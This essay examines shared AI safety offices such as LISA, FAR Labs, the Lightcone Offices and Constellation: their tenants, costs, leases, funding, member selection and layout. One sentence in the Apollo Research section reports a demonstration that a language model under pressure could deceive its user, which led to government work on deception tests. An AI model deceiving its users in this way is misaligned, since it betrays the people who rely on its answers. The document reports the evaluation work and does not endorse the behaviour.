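New organizations need people who will critique their plans early and repeatedly. They also have to apply for more funding sooner than most founders expect. Suppose a team has a 12-month grant, wants to keep six months of money in reserve, as Apollo does, and expects its next funder to take four months to decide. It must apply in its second month, before it has much work to show. Sharing an office with respected organizations may help then, since the funder can ask them about the team.

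A shared office can supply desks easily and make hiring and criticism easier. It can let a young organization operate under its legal entity and payroll only if the operator takes on the accounting and liability. Research funding mostly has to come from elsewhere.

### LISA since 2023

LISA's first tenants in September 2023 included Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact and Leap Labs, a start-up that studies how AI models work internally. The office also housed ARENA and the MATS extension, in which researchers continue their projects after the main MATS programme.

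It has moved twice since then, from Moorgate to Whitechapel and then to Shoreditch, according to *BlueDot Leaving Party*, an event invitation from BlueDot Impact. All three London locations are within a few kilometres of one another. By early 2025 the list of programmes had grown to include LASR Labs; Pivotal, a research fellowship; PIBBSS, which draws on researchers from other disciplines; and Catalyze, an incubator for AI safety organizations.

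Fox and colleagues announced a wide range of services in 2024, but some were still plans, including fiscal sponsorship and employer-of-record services, which they marked as "upcoming". They also planned annual fellowships for researchers who had already shown promise, and LISA budgeted for ten fellows. The table compares these announcements with later evidence, including how LISA was described in its 2025 advert for a chief executive.

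| Service | Position in 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Desks, meals and meeting rooms | In place | Still LISA's primary project in 2025 |
| A larger office | Planned | LISA moved and now occupies a building in Shoreditch |
| Talks and workshops | In place | Talks and hackathons continue |
| Space for training programmes | In place | Six programmes named in 2025; bookings into 2027 |
| Immigration, accommodation and operational support | Listed as available | Apollo sponsors its own staff's visas; LISA's wider support is hard to assess |
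| Fiscal sponsorship and employer of record | Upcoming | Absent from the 2025 description |
| Annual research fellowships | Planned | Absent from the 2025 description |

LISA clearly provides a building and hosts events. Its event calendar includes a conversation with the philosopher Will MacAskill, which had over 120 sign-ups, and two hackathons run with BlueDot. It is unclear whether LISA also provides administrative services, such as holding a grant or employing staff. A short description in an advert may leave things out, so a founder should ask LISA directly and have another sponsor ready.

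An office has good reason to drop plans to become a fiscal sponsor. A sponsor has to check contracts, file accounts and deal with employment disputes, and a mistake in one project can endanger the charity that hosts all the others. LISA's five staff were probably more useful running one building well than taking on this work too.

LISA's small team advertised for a chief executive in early 2025. When a reader asked who had been in charge until then, LISA said it had never had a chief executive and was led jointly by its operations director, Mike Brozowski, and its research director, James Fox.

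LISA's trustees are legally responsible for the charity. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six in 2026. Charles Ciumei KC is the chair, and Connor Campbell joined in March 2026. Two others have close ties to the field: Ryan Kidd of MATS, who co-founded LISA, and Adam Gleave, a founder of FAR AI who has been its chief executive. Gleave's place on the board lets LISA learn from FAR Labs, but it also makes the two offices less independent of each other than their separate names and cities suggest.

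LISA offers four kinds of membership: affiliate, visiting, resident and organization. This lets a team begin with one visitor or one desk and expand later.

In its early funding proposal, LISA listed five papers by people who worked mainly from its office as part of its track record. One of them introduced a way of using sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to separate the concepts mixed together inside a language model. It came out in 2023, so its authors had worked at LISA for at most four months by then. Apollo's first-year report lists it among papers that Lee Sharkey, one of Apollo's leaders, supervised with MATS scholars. MATS and Sharkey seem to deserve more of the credit than the newly opened office.

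### FAR Labs and the organization that runs it

FAR Labs opened in Berkeley the same month the Lightcone Offices closed. Some people who lost their desks in the closure probably moved there, since few other places in the city offered AI safety researchers a desk among colleagues. But FAR AI's announcement doesn't mention the Lightcone Offices or where FAR Labs' tenants had worked before, so we can't conclude from the dates alone that FAR AI opened the office to take in people from Lightcone.

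The office grew quickly at first, from about 30 members to about 40 around the end of 2023, but had barely grown further by September 2025. This may have been deliberate, since everyone can know everyone else in an office of that size.

Unlike LISA, FAR AI does its own research. Its staff needed desks from the first day, so the office would not be empty while FAR AI looked for tenants. It had also built a computing cluster for its own researchers and partner organizations, which an ordinary landlord would be unlikely to offer. A weekly seminar brought in speakers from outside and from tenants such as AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop. The seminar may help a small organization more than better office space would, because it provides a regular audience of informed colleagues.

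Running the office also took people away from other work. Around the end of 2023, FAR AI's operations team of three supported its researchers, ran the office and organized its events, including a workshop for 140 people. By 2025, FAR AI had a community manager and was hiring a full-time manager for the space. *Co-working Space Manager* lists ordering meals, dealing with cleaners, controlling access, rearranging rooms and welcoming visitors among the duties. A research organization that opens its spare desks to others has to do much of this every day, regardless of its own research deadlines.

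FAR AI has since begun making grants. According to the *Programs* page on its website, it uses a $12 million grant from Coefficient Giving to support academics and independent researchers, and considers only people nominated by trusted experts. Independent researchers also rent desks at FAR Labs, so one of them could in principle depend on FAR AI for both a workplace and a salary. The four current grants listed on the page all go to university researchers, which is somewhat reassuring. FAR AI could separate its roles as landlord and funder more firmly by having someone outside the office decide on any application from a resident.

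### Apollo Research

Apollo Research already had a team, an agreed research agenda and some funding when it moved into LISA. Its launch announcement in 2023, about three months before LISA opened, described a starting team of eight, many of whom had worked together before. Apollo had enough money to begin but needed another $1.4 million for its first year. Its fiscal sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research charity.

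In its first year, Apollo showed government representatives at Britain's AI Safety Summit that a language model under pressure could deceive its user. The new AI Safety Institute then hired it to build tests for deception. By May 2024, Apollo had received money from seven philanthropic sources and signed two commercial contracts. By the end of 2024, it had also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

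LISA's contribution to this is hard to identify. Apollo's founders brought the agenda, and Rethink Priorities provided the legal home. Open Philanthropy supported Apollo from June 2023, before LISA existed, and later gave a further $2,178,700, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. Timing also mattered, because the British government became interested in testing AI models just as Apollo was learning to do it in London. Apollo's report on its first year covers its successes and mistakes in some detail without crediting an office. This is weak evidence against LISA's importance, since a report to donors has little reason to discuss office space, but it doesn't support a large claim for LISA either.

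LISA most plausibly helped Apollo by putting it near MATS scholars, who were possible employees and collaborators. Apollo's staff supervised and mentored MATS scholars, and the MATS extension was in the same office. However, Apollo's founders already knew MATS well and could have supervised its scholars from another building. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, also joined LISA's advisory board, so Apollo helped shape the office as well as use it.

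Apollo's difficulties show more clearly that an office doesn't provide outside feedback or official advisers. Apollo kept its interpretability research private for the first six months because it feared that publishing might speed up AI development. Losing outside feedback was a bigger drawback than it had expected. It also regretted going nine months without official advisers, when it relied on informal conversations with experts. By April 2024 it had three advisers and met with them regularly.

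Part of this period overlapped with Apollo's first months at LISA, where capable critics worked nearby. But they could not criticise work that Apollo would not show them, and informal conversations could not replace review by people who had agreed to read its plans. An operator could arrange this kind of review with little effort by recruiting a few residents to read each new organization's plans in confidence every month or two.

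Apollo took much longer than planned to leave its fiscal sponsor. In 2023 it expected to leave within six to twelve months, and at the end of 2024 within the next quarter. Apollo Research (2026) was still describing the move in January 2026, when it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. An outside firm valued the intellectual property Apollo wanted to take with it, and the new company bought that property from the nonprofit. Founders who might want to become a company should ask a sponsor at the start who will own their work and how they could leave.

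Apollo Research has since grown much larger, with about 35 people in London and elsewhere in Europe in mid-2026. It had also opened a three-person office in San Francisco, which it hoped to expand to at least ten people by the end of the year, and planned to open another in Washington in June, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). It has raised money from investors and sells software that monitors AI coding agents.

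Apollo has nonetheless stayed close to LISA in London. Two job notices, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* from autumn 2025 and *Security Operations Engineer* from early 2026, describe an Apollo office in a building shared with LISA. The second role includes running Apollo's first company-wide security training. An organization that tests unreleased models has to control who can overhear or enter, which is harder in an open room with changing neighbours. A separate office in the same building gives Apollo that control, and its staff can still have lunch with everyone else.

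### MATS at FAR Labs

MATS was a tenant of FAR Labs by the end of 2023. It already ran programmes in Berkeley and London, so unlike a typical young organization, it didn't need FAR Labs to help it find its first staff or persuade funders that it was serious.

FAR Labs gave MATS a place to work in Berkeley near other safety researchers. The office had only about 40 members, so MATS probably used it for staff or a few researchers rather than a whole cohort. A cohort needs many desks for only several weeks, so a venue such as Lighthaven suits it better than an office.

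FAR AI's 2025 notice gives a total but no names, and its programmes page doesn't list tenants, so neither shows whether MATS still has desks at FAR Labs. MATS has continued to operate, but its mentors, funding and applicants came from its own programme, and it could spread its work across several buildings. Its survival therefore shouldn't be counted as a success of FAR Labs, nor its departure, if it has moved out, as a failure.

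Both histories suggest that these offices did more to house organizations that already had good prospects than to create new ones. Office space can still be worth paying for. If LISA saved Apollo's leaders a month of finding, furnishing and running premises in their first year, it gave them a month they badly needed for research or fundraising. But a founder with no colleagues, funding or plan would need more help than Apollo or MATS did.

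### How an incubator differs

An incubator chooses founders in batches, works with them for a fixed period and expects them to make certain decisions by set dates. An office usually admits people who have already decided what to do, and they can stay as long as they remain suitable and pay.

Apollo tried to invent a new interpretability framework and technique in about nine months, and tested them on large models before it was sure of the results on small ones. It later concluded that the scope had been too wide. A reviewer who demanded a result on a small model after three months might have exposed the problem sooner. But that deadline could also push founders towards safe projects with quick results, which would be bad for a field that still needs new ideas.

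Survival rates would be a poor way to compare incubators with shared offices, because an incubator can reject nearly all its applicants and an office can favour organizations that already have money.

An incubator can produce new safety organizations without a shared office. Apart Research, which works mainly online, finds promising people through weekend hackathons, then develops their projects in two further stages. It reports that its alumni founded Geodesic Research and Asymmetric Security, though it doesn't show that they would have done something else without the programme. Remote founders who want office space still have to find it.

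LISA has combined a shared office with an incubator by housing Catalyze's programme. Founders can get a timetable and advice from the programme, and meet potential hires or critics in the building. LISA's planned fellowships would have given individual researchers some of the same structure, with a meeting every two weeks and a progress report every three months.

A team like Apollo, with eight people and starter funding, should choose the office and arrange its own reviewers. Two people who have only an idea should try the incubator first. A free desk could even harm them, because a pleasant place to work makes it easier to put off deciding whether the idea is any good.

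### Where offices of this kind go wrong

A successful tenant may leave, and the office then loses much of its daily activity. BlueDot Impact started at LISA with a handful of people and, three years later, announced that most of its staff were moving to San Francisco. When it advertised for a *Head of Talent*, it had raised $25 million in 2025 and wanted to hire 20 people within a year.

BlueDot left to open an office in another city. It thanked LISA warmly in its invitation and didn't complain about a shortage of desks, so the move looks more like a graduation than a failure. LISA still has to replace an early member that helped run its events. It would face a bigger gap if Apollo left. Apollo's 35 people would take up 29% of the 120 places in LISA's early plan, assuming Apollo used that space and everyone worked there. Operators can prepare by asking large tenants for several months' notice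 and keeping a waiting list of smaller ones.

Trainees can also crowd out residents, though nobody appears to have documented this at LISA. If an office had 120 desks and residents normally used 100, 30 trainees arriving for five weeks would leave ten people without a desk. The meeting rooms, kitchen and phone booths would fill up well before the desks did. Residents without a fixed desk would probably suffer most, and they are often the independent researchers the office most wanted to help.

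A less visible drawback is that residents have to keep introducing themselves. With six programmes coming and going, a researcher at LISA could have new neighbours every few weeks. Some will enjoy meeting them and find collaborators or employees, while others may start to avoid conversation. An operator could put cohorts on a separate floor but keep lunch shared, and cap the number of trainees present at once.

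At FAR Labs, the greater risk is that the operator, FAR AI, will fill the space with its own staff. FAR AI grew from 12 full-time staff around the end of 2023 to over 30 by 2025, while the number of people it reported in the office barely changed. If all its staff worked there and the totals included them, the number of people from other organizations would have fallen from about 28 of 40 to perhaps 12 of 42. Either assumption may be wrong, and there is no documented case of FAR AI pushing out a tenant to make room for its own employees. A prospective member could find out by asking how many people from other organizations use the office each week.

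The operator can also favour its own team in smaller ways, such as giving them the quiet rooms or introducing visiting funders to them first. Tenants may also compete with the operator for grants and staff. FAR AI could limit favouritism by reserving a fixed number of desks for outsiders and publishing its rules for booking rooms.

LISA has few employees of its own to favour, but its board could face a similar conflict. MATS uses the building, which could put Kidd on both sides of a decision. If MATS and another programme want the same floor in the same month, he should take no part in the decision. There is no evidence that he has acted improperly. The trustees could protect both him and the other tenants by putting that rule in writing.

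## Paying for the office

Rent made up about 60% of the cost of the Lightcone Offices, and food and drink another 30%. Lightcone published a monthly budget when it closed the offices, and later said that about 100 people had standing access. Lightcone estimated that it had paid about one and a half times as much rent as it needed to, so the table shows the cost per person both at the rent it paid and at the rent it would probably have paid on a long lease.

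| Monthly cost | As reported | With the rent on a long lease |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $70,000 | $46,667 |
| Food and drink | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Contractors | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Lightcone's staff time | $6,250 | $6,250 |
| Total | $116,250 | $92,917 |
| Per person, for 100 people | about $1,160 | about $930 |

Over a year that comes to $13,950 per person, or $11,150 on a long lease. Each visit cost about $92 if 60 of the 100 people came on an average working day, and about $55 if all of them did.

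The Lightcone office had very lean staffing. Lightcone guessed that the office took $75,000 of its core team's time a year, and one manager thought he needed to be there at least a fifth of each week just to notice problems. LISA had five full-time staff. If each cost $100,000 a year, a figure assumed here for illustration, they would add about $417 a month for each of 100 residents, compared with about $63 in the Lightcone budget. An operator who wants to run programmes would therefore probably pay more than the table suggests.

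Lightcone has also published larger totals that are easy to mistake for the cost of the office alone. It reported spending $2.25 million in one year on the offices and the "Lighthouses", housing it leased separately. For 100 people, that is $22,500 each, compared with $13,950 for the office alone. Another total, $10.5 million, covers all of the organization's work that year, including $6.25 million for renovating Lighthaven.

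### Buying a building

Lightcone bought Lighthaven, a former hotel, with a loan from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. *Lighthaven DC*, a 2026 feasibility study for a similar venue in Washington, reports that the loan is for $20 million at 5%, interest-only, so Lightcone pays $1 million a year without reducing what it owes. The loan also paid for about $3.5 million of the renovation. The renovation cost $7 million to $8 million in all, near the top of what Lightcone had expected, because the buildings had more water damage and mould than it had thought.

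In 2025 Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million to run, including interest, and brought in about $3.2 million. Donations covered the difference. About $300,000 of the cost was property tax. Lightcone has applied for an exemption that would refund it, which would bring the venue very close to breaking even for the year.

It got there by selling events, which bring in far more per person than desks do. Lightcone's announcement *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* gives a typical price of $100 to $250 per person per day. A month at the Lightcone Offices cost about as much per person as five to twelve days at those rates. If 100 daily residents alone had to cover Lighthaven's interest, each would have to pay $10,000 a year before any other costs, compared with $5,600 for rent at the Lightcone Offices on a long lease. The comparison is rough because the campus also has bedrooms and gardens,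 but it suggests that an operator who wants only an office should rent.

An owner may gain if property prices rise. Lightcone thought $20 million was a reasonable value for the renovated campus, but that most buyers would turn it back into an ordinary hotel and might pay only about $15 million. A sale at that price would leave $5 million of the loan unpaid.

A venue also takes years to fill. In 2023 Lightcone forecast $1 million in rental income for the coming year, less than a third of what it earned in 2025. *Lighthaven DC* warns that a new venue will almost certainly look like a failure after 15 months, with the renovation late and few paying customers. The study proposes a $12 million loan and a $6 million grant, with $5 million of the grant set aside for the first two and a half years of interest and running costs. Its author would not buy a building with less than two years of costs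 in the bank, whatever the revenue forecast.

### Who has paid so far

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has made large grants to both LISA and Constellation. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) describes LISA's largest award, and its *Constellation* (2023) describes the funding for the Berkeley office. Good Ventures' *Constellation* (2024) gives the date of Constellation's largest funding, which came as two grants.

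| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | £640,000 over two years | Probably before July 2024 | Coworking space |
| LISA | £563,600 | July 2024 | General support |
| LISA | £1,268,000 | March 2025 | General support |
| Constellation | $3,000,000 | June 2023 | Office space |
| Constellation | $16,750,000 | June 2024 | Programmes and related running costs |
| Constellation | $3,200,000 | After June 2023 | General support |

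Open Philanthropy gave FAR Labs much less, $280,000, which is consistent with FAR Labs covering its day-to-day costs from members' dues. The latest dated award in the table is from March 2025, so a prospective donor should ask LISA and Constellation who funds them now.

These grants are a poor guide to what a desk costs. LISA's 2025 grant was worth about $1.65 million, or $13,700 for each of the 120 places in its early plan. If the grant was meant to last a year and the building holds 120 people, that is very close to the Lightcone figure. Constellation's money also pays for fellowships, workshops and research, so dividing it by the number of residents wouldn't show the cost of a desk.

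Constellation earned $1.06 million from services in 2023, enough to cover 38% of that year's expenses, according to Cause IQ's summary of its tax filing. Some of this probably came from members' fees, though the category can include other income. Most of its other revenue that year was a $4.3 million transfer from Redwood when the two organizations separated. At the end of 2024 Constellation had $18.3 million in assets, according to Lucido Data. That should let it keep operating if a grant arrives late, unless donors have restricted most of the money to particular programmes.

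*Lighthaven DC* claims that nonprofit coworking spaces in this community don't usually support themselves financially. Its examples are Mox, the Network on Emerging Threats in Washington, Collider in New York and, with less confidence, Constellation. It attributes this mostly to turnover. People give up their desks when a project fails, when they join a larger organization, or when a project succeeds and outgrows the space, so the operator has to keep finding new tenants.

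### Free desks, sliding fees and full price

An operator that doesn't charge for desks has to ration them some other way, usually by deciding whose work it values. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, came to dislike the results. In a later comment on Lightcone's closure announcement, he wrote that charging for most things at Lighthaven had made its social dynamics "a lot less weird and sycophantic". He now prefers to charge whenever possible, even if that prevents many worthwhile arrangements.

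His argument is plausible, since someone whose free desk depends on the operator's goodwill has a reason to flatter the operator. But Lighthaven also has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own team, and it mostly hosts programmes. Those changes may have improved the atmosphere as much as the prices did.

Charging full price would keep out many of the people an office could help most. At $930 a month, a desk would cost 19% of a $60,000 grant but only 7% of a $150,000 salary. Independent researchers and newcomers tend to have incomes nearer $60,000, and they often have no employer to pay for a desk. Free desks also exclude people, but less visibly. The operator turns away strangers whose work it can't judge, and they may never learn why.

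A sliding fee can help, as long as there are empty desks. One more resident at the Lightcone Offices would have added about $350 a month in food costs and little else, so it would have been worth accepting anyone suitable who could pay $400, even though the average cost was nearly three times as high. Once the office is full, someone paying $400 takes a desk from someone who might pay $930, and the operator has to decide whether the discount is worth $530 a month.

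Lighthaven negotiates its prices in a similar way, trying to split the difference between its costs and the value of the space to the customer. If an event costs $10,000 to host and the organizer would pay up to $20,000, the price is $15,000. The organizer can save money by claiming a lower limit, so the method relies on trust. It would be harder to use for individual desks, because the operator would have to ask every resident about their finances, and some would feel they had to say they were short of money. A published discount for anyone without an employer would be much less awkward, though less precise.

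Fees can also show whether people want the office. Someone who pays $930 a month from money they could spend on anything must think the desk is worth at least that much. Payment from a grant's office budget is weaker evidence, because the researcher may be unable to spend that money on anything else. A funder could learn more by offering researchers a choice between a desk and the same sum in cash. Open Philanthropy has at least tried paying the user, giving the Oxford AI Safety Initiative £14,500 for access fees at a shared office, according to its *Giving What We Can general support*. If a group can take such a grant to another building, operators have to compete for it.

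People who rarely use an office have little reason to give up free access, but a monthly fee would prompt them to reconsider. A daily fee would discourage the casual visits that make an office worth having. Residents who pay full price may come to see themselves as customers and feel less obliged to help newcomers, so an operator who expects this help should put it in the membership agreement.

### A long lease on yearly grants

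Lightcone paid a high rent in exchange for the freedom to leave. A two-year lease at $46,667 a month, with no right to leave early or sublet, would have cost it $1.12 million however long the office stayed open. The flexible arrangement, at $70,000 a month, would have cost less only if the office closed within 16 months. The Lightcone Offices lasted almost 20 months, so the two-year lease would have saved about $280,000. Compared with a five-year lease at $46,667 a month, the flexible arrangement would have been cheaper if the office closed within 40 months.

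A five-year lease is risky for an operator funded by yearly grants. If the first year's money is certain and each renewal has an 80% chance, the chance of receiving all four renewals is 41%. The operator could owe rent on a building it can no longer afford to staff. It should negotiate a right to leave early and keep enough money in reserve to cover its costs until it can leave. With six months' notice, the long-lease budget above would require a reserve of about $560,000.

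An office can lose a funder for reasons that have little to do with the office, as happened to Lightcone. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had paid for much of Lightcone's spending before it collapsed in 2022, and Lightcone later had to settle with the exchange's bankruptcy estate. Then Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, withdrew from the broad area Lightcone worked in. Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, although the grantmaker responsible thought well of LessWrong.

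Lightcone put off its 2024 interest payment on Lighthaven and had to pay $2 million in 2025. A commercial lender might have been less willing to wait than Tallinn was. In late 2025, with less than a month of money left, Lightcone told donors that it would probably shut down and start selling the campus unless it raised $1.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, offered to add 12.5% to donations, up to $325,000. *Lighthaven DC* describes the appeal as successful but calls it regrettable that the campus was ever at risk.

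Income from tenants gives an operator less protection against losing its main funder if that funder also supports the tenants. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave ARENA, which runs its bootcamp at LISA, £845,790 in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding this kind of work, LISA could lose its grant and some of its tenants' fees in the same year. When an operator reports that half its income comes from fees, a donor should ask how much of that fee income came from grants by the operator's main funder.

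### How much extra work would justify the cost

A funder can calculate how much more productive a free desk must make a researcher to cover its cost. Suppose a researcher costs $150,000 a year in pay and overheads, works 230 days, and produces work worth exactly what it costs. A desk that costs the funder $13,950 a year then has to make the researcher 9.3% more productive, the equivalent of 21 extra days of work a year. The table repeats the calculation for a cheaper lease and for an independent researcher on $60,000. The last row assumes that the researcher would otherwise rent a commercial desk for $500 a month, so the productivity gain has to cover only the difference between that rent and the cost of the office desk.

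| Situation | Extra cost a year | Gain needed at $150,000 | Gain needed at $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free desk at Lightcone's actual cost | $13,950 | 9.3% (21 days) | 23% (53 days) |
| Free desk on a long lease | $11,150 | 7.4% (17 days) | 19% (43 days) |
| Long lease, replacing a $500 commercial desk | $5,150 | 3.4% (8 days) | 8.6% (20 days) |

The targets in the table are higher for people with small grants, even though a newcomer's pay may be a poor measure of what their work is worth. A funder who thinks the work is worth twice its cost can halve every percentage. Charging residents doesn't change the target if the same funder pays their grants, because the funder still pays for the office.

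Eight extra days a year seems achievable for someone who would otherwise have to find and manage their own office, but 21 is a lot to expect from conveniences such as better lunches. The gains will also be uneven. If only one resident in four benefits, that person has to become 37% more productive to cover the cost of all four desks, which would probably take a new project or a much better job. An office can also pay for itself by keeping people in the field. If one researcher who would otherwise have left stays and does a year's work worth $150,000, that covers the cost of nearly 11 free desks.

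The Lightcone Offices cost about $1.4 million a year, as much as nine researchers at $150,000 each. Funders should take this comparison seriously, particularly in London, where LISA's founders described capable people who couldn't find jobs. If good candidates are available to hire, an office for 100 people has to contribute more than nine extra researchers would to justify that cost.

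## Choosing members and arranging contact

The Lightcone Offices cost as much as nine researchers' salaries, so choosing residents in effect meant deciding how to spend that money. Lightcone's staff admitted some applicants because they respected their work on reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They admitted others for their good standing in the effective altruism community, which might come from widely read research or a large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX. They turned away anyone they expected to repel many residents, whether because the person lacked basic social skills, frightened people or had broken important norms, such as those against lying and sexual assault.

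When the office closed, its manager, Ben Pace, wrote that good standing had dominated his choices of members for the previous 12 months. He had come to think that it let in people who had done no great work he knew of and who weren't there because they cared about ethics. A manager can find out in a minute whether someone has a large grant, while judging their research could take days, so standing is a tempting test. An office that relies on it repeats the funder's mistakes and gives ambitious people a reason to imitate whatever earns grants. One person at the office told Pace that they often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or was working out how the community handed out rewards.

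Oliver Habryka regretted a different part of the policy. He gave in to strong social pressure to exclude interesting but slightly awkward people, and later called this probably a terrible mistake. The policy made that mistake easy because one rule covered both poor social skills and sexual assault. An operator should treat the two separately. Accusations of misconduct need an investigation, but a trial week can be enough to find out whether an awkward person is hard to work with.

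Neither man reported how many people the office had turned away, and both had lost confidence in the community around it. They identified likely mistakes but did not say how common they were.

### How the other offices choose

According to Fox and colleagues, the leads of LISA's member organizations sit on an advisory board that helps staff evaluate applications, and LISA seeks references from MATS mentors, PhD supervisors and employers. Most residents need a record of good safety research or a convincing reference, as well as signs of humility and curiosity. The board can judge technical work that an office manager could not, but its members may compete with an applicant for grants and staff, and they could mistake bluntness for a lack of humility.

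FAR Labs requires only that members currently work in AI safety. FAR AI gives organizations priority, so their hiring managers decide who uses most of the desks. Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks, according to FAR AI's *Programs* page, which lets both sides try the arrangement before discussing membership.

According to its *Programs* page, Constellation gives standing access to established people and organizations already in its network whose work would benefit from being nearby. Most newcomers therefore need to start with a fellowship or a short visit. In a call for Visiting Fellows, Constellation sought people who had spent little time in the office and either had a mentor or could direct their own work. Alex Mallen, who now works at Redwood, told Constellation that without the fellowship he probably wouldn't have moved to Berkeley or got his job, at least not within the following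 year. The fellowship is open only to people who can spend several months in Berkeley.

Constellation also seeks out potential participants. It advertised for someone to find promising people for its hosting programmes and design a selection process for each group, from short-term visitors to ongoing members. Outreach can find capable people who have never heard of the office, but a recruiter who relies on friends' suggestions will mostly find friends of residents.

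Mox fast-tracks people from its guest programme if they apply for full membership. This saves work, but it passes over people with no employer.

The last two columns of the table are inferences from each rule, not counts of who applied or was rejected.

| Office | Main route in | Whom the rule favours | Whom it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices | Staff's respect for the work, or good standing in the community | People whom funders and well-known researchers already trust | Outsiders and awkward people |
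| LISA | Research record or reference, judged with member organizations | Researchers with known supervisors | Career changers, and people with unfashionable ideas |
| FAR Labs | Application showing current work in the field | Funded organizations | Independent researchers, and people between jobs |
| Constellation | Existing network, fellowships and visits | Established people, and newcomers free to travel | People tied to another city by family or visas |
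| Mox's guest programme | Employment at a partner organization | Staff of organizations Mox already knows | Independent researchers |

All five rules favor people who already have connections. An operator could partly correct for this by setting aside two or three desks for applicants with no reference from inside the building, and asking two researchers to judge a sample of each applicant's work without seeing the applicant's name. How selection affects the opinions people share in an office is a separate problem.

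Many MATS participants used the Lightcone Offices for two and a half months. Pace thought a four-day workshop would have been a better way to get to know them before investing more in a few. In four days, an operator can see how someone argues and responds to criticism, but learns less about whether that person can finish a project, so the operator should still ask for written work.

### Choosing the mix

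Individually good applicants can still make a poor group. If an office admits 30 newcomers and three experienced researchers, most of the newcomers will have nobody to review their work. The number of newcomers should depend on how much help the experienced researchers have promised. Suppose 12 of an office's 40 people could supervise a newcomer, and six of them each agree to spend two hours a week on it. If each newcomer needs two hours of review a week, the office has room for six newcomers. The operator shouldn't count on informal help from the other six potential supervisors.

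Evidence is mixed on whether researchers gain more from contact within their own field or across fields. At Harvard, doctors gained most from meeting others in the same clinical area, while at Jussieu, laboratories with different topics seemed to gain more. A sensible compromise is to admit at least three people in each specialty and then add people from neighbouring fields. If everyone comes in on three random days out of five, a specialist with one counterpart will find that person there on 60% of visits, and a specialist with two will find at least one of them there on 84%.

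Policy researchers who share an office with technical researchers can tell them which findings officials could act on, and learn from them which proposals would fail in practice. But a single policy researcher among 39 engineers would spend much of the week explaining how government works and have nobody to check a legal argument. People from other professions can also bring new methods. Felix Binder told Constellation that its support had been tremendously useful in his move from cognitive science to AI safety.

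Residents remember what people tried last year, and visitors bring work that residents haven't heard about. If visitors hold six of an office's 40 desks and change every quarter, the office will host 24 of them a year. A resident will then meet someone new about every two weeks, which seems manageable. If visitors held 20 desks, 80 would pass through each year, and residents might stop learning their names.

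Anders Sandberg spent most of his career as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), written when the institute closed, he recalled that short contracts had been bad for careers but had kept opportunists away and favoured people who wanted to do the work more than anything else. A shared office could get some of this benefit by reviewing each resident's access once a year. Fox and colleagues planned regular reviews of whether residents' work was still best supported at LISA. A yearly review also makes it easier to risk admitting an unusual applicant, because the place isn't permanent.

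### Walls, meals and whiteboards

Start-ups in the coworking study learned mainly from neighbours within about 20 metres, but putting everyone in one large room may reduce face-to-face contact. In *The Impact of the 'Open' Workspace on Human Collaboration* (2018), Ethan Bernstein and Stephen Turban followed employees at two corporate headquarters before and after the companies changed to more open offices. They used badges that recorded when employees were talking face to face, along with data on emails and instant messages. Face-to-face contact fell by about 70% at both sites, while electronic messages increased.

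Bernstein and Turban compared each office with its own past, so other changes at the companies could explain part of the drop. Employees in each office also shared an employer, whereas hub residents have more strangers to meet. Even so, a 70% fall is large enough that an operator shouldn't remove walls to encourage conversation. People who can see and hear everyone may put on headphones, or avoid a discussion that would disturb 30 others. Rooms for about six to 16 people, with somewhere nearby to talk, are a safer choice.

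Moving people between rooms can introduce them to new neighbours, but collaboration takes time to develop. At Jussieu, new neighbours showed no increase in joint papers for two years. People exchange useful tips sooner, so one move a year is a reasonable compromise for an office. The operator should normally move whole teams and avoid moving anyone in the middle of a project with a neighbour.

Meals need less planning. In its call for Visiting Fellows, Constellation described a common pattern in which someone mentions a project over lunch, another person suggests an idea or offers to help, and they are soon working together. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research organization Epoch AI, told Constellation that every lunch there led to rich discussions about AI's future. These accounts come from Constellation's own publicity and don't show how often lunch leads to a project. Since the start-ups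 tended to lunch with neighbours who resembled them, an operator could assign tables at one lunch a week and let people choose on the other four days.

Sandberg gave FHI's whiteboards much of the credit for its conversations. He often learned of new developments from the main board rather than from a meeting or an email. When he worked out a quick calculation there, others would join in to criticise it, and the discussion sometimes grew into a long collaboration. He found boards in private offices much less useful for this. Small boards also worked badly because people had to erase them too soon. When FHI moved to another floor, he insisted on more boards and got a set that wrapped about 200 degrees around one room.

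This evidence comes from one enthusiastic user, and most people at FHI shared an employer and a set of research questions. But a whiteboard is cheap enough to try anyway. The best place for it is probably between the desks and the kitchen, where people pass it several times a day and can talk without disturbing anyone.

Talks help people find out who works on what, provided residents give some of them. A visiting speaker may fill the room without helping residents learn about one another. A ten-minute talk by a resident who is stuck on a problem gives the audience an easy way to start a conversation afterwards.

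Introductions can connect people who would never sit together or attend the same talk. In *Expression of Interest*, a job notice for its programmes team, Constellation distinguished between helping people exchange ideas, pool their work on a shared goal, and avoid duplicating each other's projects. The distinction is useful because two teams may need only a half-hour conversation to discover that they are building the same tool. A good introduction gives both people an idea of what they might discuss and lets either decline.

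### Keeping secrets in a shared kitchen

In an office shared by nonprofits, companies and government, some people know things that others there must not learn. For example, an employee of an AI company may know when its next model is due. An evaluator may have found a flaw in that model and be about to test a competitor's. An official may know which rules a government is considering. Any of them could reveal something through a careless remark, an unlocked screen or a diagram on the whiteboard that Sandberg recommends.

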